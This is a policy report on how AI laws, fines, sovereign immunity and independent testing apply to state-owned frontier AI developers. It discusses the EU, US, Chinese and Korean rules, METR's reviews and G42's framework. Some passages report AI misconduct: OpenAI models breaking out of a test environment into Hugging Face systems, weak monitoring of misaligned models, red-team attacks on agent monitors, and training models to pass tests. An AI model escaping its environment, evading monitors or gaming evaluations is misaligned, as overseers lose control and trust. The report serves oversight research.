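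The heavier duties in both states apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million. Both laws also count the revenue of affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer and anyone under the same control, so a young state-owned company can exceed the threshold even if its own revenue is small. PIF controls Humain and also the telephone company stc, which alone earns many times the threshold. It is harder to tell whether a laboratory or ministry qualifies, since its funding comes from public budgets that may not count as revenue. If it does not qualify, it faces no penalty in New York for missing a report, because those fines apply only to large developers.

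RAISE also requires large developers to disclose their owners. A privately held developer has to list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, but a publicly traded one lists only those with 50% or more. If the law applied to Humain today, the company would have to name both PIF and Aramco. After a stock market listing, it would have to name only PIF. If PIF's stake then fell below 50%, Humain would not have to name any owner, even though the fund might still control the company. OpenAI would not have to disclose a 5% federal stake if its shares were publicly traded.

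National laboratories also raise a constitutional problem. The contractor that runs Lawrence Livermore in California is a private company. But federal law ranks above state law, and in *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988) the US Supreme Court explained that a state cannot directly regulate a federally owned facility doing federal work, even when a contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly allows this. Congress has not allowed it for AI. Both state laws also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk, which would give the contractor another defence.

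### China and South Korea

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, with no exemption for state-owned companies. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm, and in practice it needs approval before launch. China Telecom's AI institute has to go through this process for a public chatbot, just as Z.ai does.

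The measures exempt companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it as a service to the public in mainland China. The exemption covers a ministry's internal model and a model that a Chinese state company sells only abroad. Even a developer that is not exempt may not have to show whether its model could help with a cyberattack, because the assessments concentrate on illegal content, including political content.

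South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the European approach. It applies to any "AI business operator", which includes state agencies as well as companies and individuals. It also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks. The law exempts AI developed and used only for national defence or national security, as specified by presidential decree. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which even a small company could pay.

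### US federal law

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording. If Congress displaced SB 53 and RAISE, the federal definition of a developer would matter more than the definitions in those two laws.

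A federal law that simply copied the word "person" from California's law would probably not cover federal bodies. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied a presumption that "person" in a federal statute excludes the federal government unless there is good evidence that Congress meant to include it. Congress would therefore have to name national laboratories or the Pentagon to cover them.

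In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test AI with a high impact on people's rights or safety before using it. The instruction does not apply to national security systems, and a president can change it without Congress's approval.

### The laws applied to the three developers

The table assumes that each model is large enough to meet the size thresholds.

| Law | Wholly state-owned company selling abroad | US national laboratory | Defence ministry's in-house model |
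|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered if it sells in the EU | Covered only if it releases the model in the EU as a commercial activity | Not covered |
| California SB 53 | Probably covered | Doubtful, because of federal immunity | Almost certainly not covered |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably covered if it operates in New York | Doubtful, for the same reason | Not covered |
| China's generative AI measures | Covered only if it serves the public in mainland China | Not covered unless it does the same | Not covered |
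| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Covered if it affects Korean users | Covered only if its model affects the Korean market or users | Not covered |
| US federal law | No such law | No such law | No such law |

The state-owned exporter is therefore about as exposed to the law as a private company would be. The national laboratory is not covered because the EU's law names public authorities but applies only once a model is released, while California's and New York's laws apply from training onward but probably can't regulate a federal facility. None of these laws covers the defence ministry's model. Few countries would let foreigners inspect their military software, but the laws also don't require the ministry's own government to have anyone outside the ministry inspect it.

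For now, the size thresholds may matter more than any of these definitions. Engineers estimate training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this comes to about 6 × 10^24 operations. That is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk and faces the strictest duties, and below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York.

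For humain-m3, the trillion tokens of further training add at most about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. California and New York also count the original training run, so the total depends on what MiniMax did. Even if all 428 billion parameters were used for every token, which is unusual in models of this size, reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 39 trillion tokens, so the model is probably below it. A state-owned developer today may therefore have no obligations under California's law for the same reason as a small private developer, which is that its models take too little computation to train. The gaps in the definitions will start to matter when state-owned developers train larger models.

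### Fines on public bodies

If a state-owned developer is covered by the EU AI Act and breaks its rules for general-purpose models, the European Commission can fine it under *Article 101*. The maximum is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, with no exception for public bodies. A developer with €200 million in turnover could be fined up to €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €6 million. If the Commission could also count the turnover of a parent company with €100 billion, the maximum would be about €3 billion.

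How far up the chain of state ownership the Commission could go is unsettled. In a 2016 merger case involving the Chinese nuclear company CGN, it treated China's state-owned energy companies as one group because it was not convinced that they made decisions independently of SASAC. The decision was about the Commission's power to review a merger, not about a fine, but the reasoning could be extended to TeleAI's parent.

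When national regulators enforce the parts of the Act that cover AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, each member state decides how far they can fine its public authorities. European data protection law has a nearly identical clause. Germany has used it to bar fines on public authorities, except for public enterprises that compete in the market. France exempts the state, and Ireland caps fines on public bodies at €1 million unless they act as businesses. Governments may well make similar choices for AI, but rules like Germany's and Ireland's would still allow full fines on a state-owned company that sells to customers.

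The Omnibus may have narrowed this gap. Its new provisions let the AI Office fine a provider that developed both a model and the system built on it. They apply most of the Act's rules on fines, but not the paragraph that lets governments spare their own authorities. Read literally, the provisions mean the office could fine a public body that its own government has spared. The fine would go to the EU budget, so that government would lose the money.

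Collecting a fine could still be difficult. Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes the Commission's fines directly enforceable against "persons other than States". A state-owned company is normally a separate legal person, but a ministry is part of the state. If a ministry refused to pay, the Commission would probably have to take the country to the EU's Court of Justice.

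The EU's own institutions get the most lenient treatment. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 23* confirms that the AI Act covers them when they act as providers or users of AI systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine them up to €1.5 million for using a prohibited form of AI and up to €750,000 for other breaches. The fines go into the EU's general budget, which also funds the institutions. The Act deliberately limits how severe a fine can be by requiring that it not affect the institution's effective operation.

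In December 2023 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined the Ministry of Defence £350,000 for emails that exposed the details of 265 Afghans seeking relocation after the Taliban took power. The regulator had halved the amount under its policy of smaller fines for public bodies. It reasoned that a large fine takes money from public services and can punish the victims a second time. Fines also go to the Treasury, which funds the ministry.

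Fines can still influence a state-owned company, because it has its own accounts and its managers may lose a bonus or a promotion if profits fall, even though the state as a whole has lost nothing. But the fine would have to be large. A California Legislature analysis puts SB 53's maximum at $1 million per violation, and New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Three million dollars is just over 0.1% of what Aramco agreed to pay for its stake in Humain.

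### Sovereign immunity

*Sovereign immunity* is the legal rule that a state, and sometimes its companies, cannot be sued or punished in certain courts. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign governments and companies in which they directly own a majority of the shares, with an exception for commercial activity connected to the United States. Courts decide whether an activity is commercial by its nature rather than its motive, so a government that sells access to a chatbot is engaged in commercial activity even if it does so for national prestige.

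Humain might not have immunity. In *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court held that for a company to qualify through share ownership, a foreign state must own the majority of its shares directly, not through another company. Humain's shares belong to PIF and Aramco. If American courts treated PIF as separate from the Saudi state, Humain would generally not qualify on this basis.

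PIF has already lost one argument of this kind. In 2023 a federal court in California ordered the fund and its governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, to hand over documents in a lawsuit between the PGA Tour and LIV Golf, the rival golf league that PIF finances. The court found that running a golf league was commercial activity. The parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question. Al-Rumayyan also sits on Humain's board. If Humain sold a language model in California, that would seem no less commercial than running a golf league.

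Many other countries make the same distinction. Britain has done so since 1978, and China, which used to insist on absolute immunity, adopted a commercial exception in a law that took effect in January 2024. But whoever wins a case may still not get paid, because courts protect much of a foreign state's property from seizure, and a developer with no assets in the country can ignore the order.

State-owned companies can sometimes face criminal charges too. The US government prosecuted Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, for allegedly helping Iran evade sanctions. The Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the 1976 Act does not prevent criminal cases, and an appeals court rejected the bank's remaining claim to immunity in 2024. These rulings have limited relevance to SB 53 and RAISE, which provide for civil, not criminal, penalties.

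A government can have stronger immunity in its own country. Ohio tried to fine the US Energy Department for pollution at its Fernald uranium plant, but in *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not clearly agreed to such fines for past violations. Later that year, Congress changed the hazardous waste law so that states could fine federal facilities. It could allow similar fines over AI at national laboratories, but it would have to do so by statute.

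### Crown censure in Britain

Britain's health and safety duties apply to government departments and the armed forces, but these bodies cannot be prosecuted for breaching them. They are legally part of the Crown, which the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 exempts from its criminal penalties. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, instead issues a *Crown censure*, which formally records that the evidence would have given a realistic prospect of conviction without this immunity. The department's senior officials attend a hearing, but there is no fine.

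The regulator censured the Ministry of Defence in 2016 over the deaths of three army reservists, who had collapsed during a special forces selection march in the Brecon Beacons, in Wales, on a very hot day in July 2013. A censure like this has some value because an outside body investigates and publishes its conclusion, and the minister may have to answer for it in Parliament. But it depends on the government being embarrassed by the findings and letting its regulator publish them. A censure procedure would do much less in Abu Dhabi or Moscow, where the press and parliament are far less free to follow it up.

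Parliament has also chosen to lift the immunity in some cases. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 lets prosecutors charge government departments when a gross management failure causes a death, although it exempts combat and some military training. Any fine would go back to the Treasury, but a jury would still have convicted the department in public.

### Stop orders, market access and personal liability

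A stop order differs from a fine because a state owner can reimburse its developer for the fine but cannot make up the lost time. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and a provider that ignores the request risks a fine. For chatbots and other systems under its sole charge, the AI Office can go further and prohibit or withdraw the product. As a last resort, European product safety law also lets authorities order others to restrict access to a website. This is useful against a state-owned developer with no European assets, since the companies that host its service do have them.

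Loss of market access matters most to a developer that wants foreign customers. A company planning a stock market listing would find a ban on its sales in Europe hard to explain to investors. Losing market access matters little to a laboratory or ministry that sells nothing. A withdrawal order is also weak against open-weight models, because it cannot recover copies already downloaded. California and New York have no comparable power to order a dangerous model off the market. The California State Assembly's analysis describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

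Courts can sometimes stop a government's own project. The US Supreme Court halted the Tellico Dam in 1978, and the Tennessee Valley Authority could finish it only because Congress exempted the dam. In a country where the ruler can privately overrule a court, a stop order against a state-owned developer holds only as long as the ruler allows it.

The people who make the decisions can be held personally liable, and immunity protects them less than it protects the state. In 1989 a federal jury convicted three civilian managers at the US Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland of illegally storing and disposing of hazardous chemicals. The managers argued that they shared the government's immunity because they were developing chemical weapons for it, but an appeals court rejected this in *United States v. Dee* (1990). The convictions showed other federal managers that they could be prosecuted,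 even though the Army itself could not have been.

When officials can be held personally liable, prosecutors tend to identify a manager who signed the paperwork more easily than a minister who cut the budget. In the Brecon Beacons case, military prosecutors charged two soldiers who had helped run the march, and a judge dismissed the charges in 2018. Fear of prosecution can also lead staff to hide mistakes, which is a serious problem when a regulator depends on them to report incidents. None of the AI laws covered here makes an individual official criminally liable for ignoring its safety duties, so prosecutors would have to rely on general criminal law.

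## Who can independently test a government's model

A regulator can punish a developer or stop a release only if somebody has found out what the model can do. Developers run most of the tests themselves. Outsiders test some models, mostly by invitation. What they learn depends on who chose them, who pays them, what access they get and who reads the results first. A government that owns the developer can influence all of this, often without anyone breaking a rule.

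### How an owner can influence an evaluation

A government that owns an AI developer can influence a test's result by choosing the tester. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability that a competent tester would find 80% of the time. If the government hires one tester, the chance of a false all-clear is 20%. If it quietly hires five and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance rises to about 67% (1 − 0.8^5), assuming the testers make their mistakes independently. Private companies can do this too, but a government has more ways to limit who can test the model. It can demand security clearances, refuse visas to foreign experts or reserve the work for its own laboratories.

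The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from a randomised experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Normally each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and many auditors reported pollution just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and their plants went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of payment. The central fund also had no stake in the plants, whereas the Saudi state owns Humain, so a Saudi government fund that paid for audits of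 Humain would be spending the owner's money.

Testers' access varies a great deal and limits what they can learn. A tester with only the customer interface can test a model's safeguards by checking whether it refuses dangerous requests. To find out what the model could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards or stole its parameters, the tester needs a version without safeguards. Private developers often supply one to the US government's testing centre, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. To judge whether a developer would notice its own AI agents misbehaving, a tester must also see internal logs and talk to staff.

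A private company can refuse to give outsiders access to its model. A government can do the same, and it can also classify the records and make it a crime for staff to discuss them. Open-weight models such as Apertus and TeleChat are a partial exception, because anyone can download one and train it to stop refusing requests. The owner can't prevent this after release, but outsiders get only the version that the developer chose to release.

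Test results must also reach someone who can act on them. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively off the market, and worked with the company on their security before they became available again, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). A government could stop its own developer much faster, by calling its chairman. But if ministers want the model released, a tester who works for them has nobody else to report a bad result to, and may not be allowed to publish it.

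### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit research group in California, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its experience is a useful benchmark for how much an outsider can learn about a private developer. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR five passages it had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of AI models automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make, and published both versions of the review.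 A reviewer that could only approve or reject a report in private would have had less influence.

In a review dated 20 October 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Misaligned models pursue goals their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

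That last finding is the most useful for comparison with a state-owned developer. Anthropic let METR see unflattering material it had withheld from the public, and METR could tell the public which conclusion the material supported without revealing the examples. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly states that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. A strict state secrets law could make even that statement illegal.

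*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR also worked inside two companies. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company did not know about. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating why OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly access infrastructure data. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

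METR's reviews depend on the developer's consent, and even a cooperative private developer shows outsiders only part of what it has. Companies have reasons to consent, because customers, investors and employees may suspect a company that refuses of hiding something. A developer funded by a sovereign wealth fund has fewer people to reassure. No comparable review of a majority-state-owned developer is publicly known.

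### The possible testers

Governments that own developers will probably find it easiest to use their own *AI safety institute*, a government body that tests advanced models. An institute can hold security clearances and consult people who know how weapons work, and a ministry may show it material that no outsider would get. But if one minister is in charge of both the institute and the developer, the evaluation isn't independent, because that minister can appoint, pay, dismiss and silence the tester.

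A separate agency of the same state is a somewhat better tester, especially if it reports to a different minister and has a reason to want accurate results. For example, a military cyber command that defends government networks would want to know whether a state company's model can break into them. But the company may have more political influence than the agency, as China's environmental regulators found, and the cabinet or ruler can still decide a dispute in the company's favour.

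An independent statutory body has powers set out in law by parliament, and usually a head whom ministers cannot dismiss at will. An example from another field is Britain's Information Commissioner, who fined the Ministry of Defence over the Afghan emails. Such a body could test a government's model and publish the result against the government's wishes. No country appears to have set one up for advanced AI models, and it would be of little use where the ruler can quickly change the law.

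In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) prefer private auditors, both commercial and non-profit. They argue that developers shouldn't assess themselves, and that governments alone may lack the expertise, staff and speed to do the job. Their auditors would examine the whole organisation, including its security and how it makes safety decisions, not just a finished model. Miles Brundage, the lead author, runs an institute that promotes this kind of auditing, so he has a stake in the idea. But the point about government capacity is hard to dispute, given that America's main testing centre gets $10 million a year.

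The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor has to take on trust:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company says and mostly assesses a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. The proposal sets this as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
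- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

A state-owned developer would probably be harder to audit at every level. An auditor checking a private company for deception can compare its records with those of its bank, its cloud provider and its electricity supplier. In Saudi Arabia or China, the state may own some or all of these, and its intelligence services could help hide the deception. Nobody is known to have deceived an AI auditor in this way, but an auditor who wanted to rule out deception would have to consider the possibility.

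An auditor, a safety institute or a statutory body could each place assessors inside the developer. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators get access similar to that of employees, usually in the developer's own offices. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

| Tester | Can the owner-government remove or defund it? | Likely access | Who can delay a release after a bad result? |
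|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's AI safety institute | Yes, easily | Potentially very deep, including secret material | The minister who owns the developer |
| Separate agency of the same state | Yes, but another minister may object | Deep if the developer cooperates | The cabinet or ruler, unless the agency has its own powers |
| Independent statutory body | Only with difficulty, if courts and parliament defend it | Whatever the law provides | The body itself, if the law allows |
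| Private auditor | Yes, if the developer or its owner hires it | Whatever the contract provides | The developer or a regulator |
| Embedded assessors | Yes, by cancelling their passes | Similar to employees' | The developer or a regulator |

### Which audit proposals assume a private developer

Neither *Frontier AI Auditing* nor *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* focuses on state-owned developers, and some of their recommendations depend on the developer being privately owned. The clearest example is escalation. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to take serious or unresolved concerns to the board of directors or a similar body, and to an appropriate government body if that fails. Each step brings in people further from the problem at OpenAI, but an assessor at Humain who went past the board to the government would be appealing to the crown prince, who also chairs the board.

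Rules on auditors' payment and accreditation have a similar weakness. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to this body's standards. For a private developer, this guards against lax auditors, but a government that owns the developer would be approving the standards for audits of its own company.

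Disclosing an auditor's financial ties would help less in a country where the developer's owner is a client of nearly every large firm. In February 2025, news agencies reported that PIF, Humain's majority owner, had stopped giving the accounting firm PwC new consulting contracts for about a year. The reported cause was a hiring dispute, and PwC's auditing work continued. But any firm asked to audit Humain would know how much business it could lose from PIF.

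Brundage and colleagues also hope that insurers, investors and government buyers will push developers to accept audits. A state can cover its own company's losses without insurance, and may be both the company's investor and its largest customer. Foreign investors and customers could still insist on an audit, so Humain has more reason to accept one than a ministry that builds a model for itself.

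Charnock and colleagues make other recommendations that a government could accept for its own developer. They say assessors should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and that the developer should give a specific reason for refusing any request. They also want detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the assessors would say whether a redaction affects their conclusions. The main risk is that a government could misuse the exception for sensitive information because, unlike a company, it has legal power to decide what counts as a national secret.

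Oversight that focuses on internal use suits state-owned developers particularly well, because an on-site assessor could examine a model that a national laboratory never releases.

Some rules already call for outside testers. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. A state-owned company that sells in those markets could fall under either. However, the Illinois law leaves developers to hire their own auditors, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

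### The American system

The main civilian tester in the United States is CAISSI, a centre at NIST, the national standards agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with "private sector" developers and help test "commercial" systems. CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also partly promotes the industry it tests, since it is supposed to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and help the country dominate international standards.

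Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements with the centre in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that these continue in renegotiated form. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

CAISI's mandate doesn't mention models built by the government itself. If a national laboratory trained one under the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department could presumably ask CAISI to test it. But CAISI relies on that department for help. It coordinates its evaluations with other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, which ten national laboratories joined when the government set it up in November 2024. The experts best placed to test the model might therefore work for other Energy Department laboratories.

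The centre itself is struggling. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. NIST's head is now also acting director. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, two anonymous former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations. Critics fear that political staff could soften its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. Both could happen, but neither would make the centre more independent of a developer in which the government held shares.

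President Trump created a second route on 2 June 2026. His Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed several departments to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. That release comes before the public release, which news reports often give as the end of the 30 days. The order also bars the use of these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

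*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the testing framework by its August deadline but has no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Developers could train their models to pass if the test questions were public, but that doesn't explain why the public can't know which models qualify for review or what happens when one does badly. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to give frontier AI oversight to a civilian-led framework, argued that the work "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

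The order refers simply to "AI developers", so a federal laboratory could probably take part. The Pentagon's participation would be more awkward because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a Pentagon official would decide whether a model the Pentagon trained was powerful enough to be covered.

The changes of autumn 2026 were mostly voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train frontier models. The companies should monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all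 of this. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties, and his administration hasn't said how it will check compliance.

None of the six signatories is state-owned. Humain would find the fourth layer difficult to copy because only one of its current directors has no evident tie to the Saudi state.

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office as members. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, and its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence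 Force* (2026) noted that Trump did not say at the launch what powers it would have. The group puts intelligence and defence officials, whose own agencies use AI, in charge of coordinating AI policy, and it is not a testing body.

Neither CAISSI nor the NSA is publicly known to have tested a model from any majority-state-owned developer, American or foreign. The nearest case is CAISSI's assessment of an open-weight model from Z.ai, in which Chinese city funds have minority stakes. OpenAI may soon be a more important case, because if the US government accepted shares in the company, CAISSI would be testing a developer that its own government partly owned. CAISSI's parent, the Commerce Department, already holds the government's shares in Intel and could be given OpenAI's too. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes a House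 bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits, but the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors.

### The Chinese system

Unlike the American arrangements, China's registration process is compulsory for public chatbots. The developer first assesses its model against a national technical standard, either itself or through a hired tester. The 2024 version of the standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The model must answer a sample of at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The developer then applies to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which tests the model before the national office decides whether to register it.

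Officials sometimes audit models in person. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that a team had carried out its audit in a conference room at an AI company in Hangzhou. The company failed the first time without being told clearly why, and the whole process took months, so registration is a real obstacle, at least for private developers.

China has tested models from state-owned developers before release, which the United States is not known to have done, and the tester can block a launch. The first group of chatbots that Chinese authorities cleared for public release, in August 2023, included models from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a public body, and the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. China Telecom has also said that its TeleChat model completed registration.

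However, these tests mainly cover illegal and political content, on which a state company and its regulator want much the same thing, so the fact that state bodies submit to the tests is weak evidence that the tests are independent. Better evidence would come from how the regulator handled a state company's flagship model that turned out to be very good at cyberattacks. There is no public case of the Cyberspace Administration delaying a state-owned developer over such a finding.

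Other Chinese institutions do look at these dangers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks for AI models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and American models for risks including cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. It concluded that none had crossed its most serious thresholds, although some needed stronger safeguards. These tests are much closer to what CAISI does, but the laboratory trains its own models and depends on government support.

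The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 around the time of the Paris AI summit, represents China in discussions with other countries' AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions and doesn't appear to have legal power to demand access to a model. Its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the industry ministry's academy, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Tsinghua University. The Beijing academy also trains models, and Tsinghua researchers founded Z.ai. These institutions have some of the country's best safety researchers, many of whom seem to take catastrophic risks seriously. But if the association began testing Chinese models, several of its members would have to assess their own work or that of close colleagues.

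## What state-owned developers publish and what governments keep secret

Most people who want to know whether a model is dangerous rely on what its developer and the official testers publish. Since 2023, the leading private developers have settled on a rough norm of publishing a safety framework in advance, issuing a model report with each major release, and revising both when the risk changes.

Some laws now require parts of this, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the provisions. Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The EU's code of practice is stricter about updates. Signatories must revise a model report when their case for the model's safety has materially weakened, and at least every six months for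 their most capable models. But they send these reports to the European Commission's AI Office, so the public may never see them. Most models from state-owned developers are probably too small to trigger either set of rules, so voluntary pledges matter more for now.

### The Seoul and Chinese pledges

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable and to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

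The signatories also promised public transparency, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets disproportionately to the benefit. They should still share the withheld details with trusted bodies, including their home governments. This informs someone outside the company when OpenAI does it, but may not inform anyone new when the company's chair is a government's national security adviser.

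Three of the twenty signatories had notable links to a state: G42; the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), an Abu Dhabi government research institute that develops the Falcon models; and Zhipu, now Z.ai, in which Chinese city funds hold minority stakes.

By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. Of the three state-linked signatories, only G42 had published one, compared with eleven of the other seventeen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six signatories that had not: TII, Zhipu, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and Mistral AI. Three companies are too few to attribute the difference to ownership, especially when four private companies also broke the promise. MiniMax, one of the four, later built humain-m3 for Humain.

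In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate set of AI safety commitments, organised by an industry alliance that works closely with the industry ministry's research academy. They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. The companies promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and be more open about how they manage risk. These pledges overlap a good deal with those from Seoul, but they do not require companies to publish a framework with thresholds, so a company could keep all of them and still give outsiders little to check.

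### G42's framework

G42 presented its Frontier AI Safety Framework at the Paris summit. It wrote the framework with help from METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. The framework is the most detailed public safety commitment from any developer in the Gulf. METR reviewed the frameworks of twelve companies, and G42's was one of only six that contained all nine elements METR looks for.

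The framework starts with two *capability thresholds*, the points at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon, or help design new and much more damaging ones. It reaches the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that could cause critical damage. On its website, G42 lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as thresholds it may add later.

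G42 first runs a model through public and in-house benchmarks. If the model does worse on the relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that is definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it. Otherwise, G42 evaluates the model more deeply, using fine-tuning, better prompts and software tools to bring out abilities that a simple test might miss. It may also test a model in Arabic or Hindi if it is meant to work in those languages.

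The shortcut makes sense for a company some way behind the frontier, which would otherwise spend a lot of money proving the obvious. But a model can score poorly on a general benchmark and still be good at one dangerous task. The shortcut also works only if somebody has evaluated the comparison model properly and published the result.

A model that needs extra safeguards gets two ratings. G42's *deployment mitigation levels* cover misuse by authorized users, and its *security mitigation levels* cover theft of the model's parameters.

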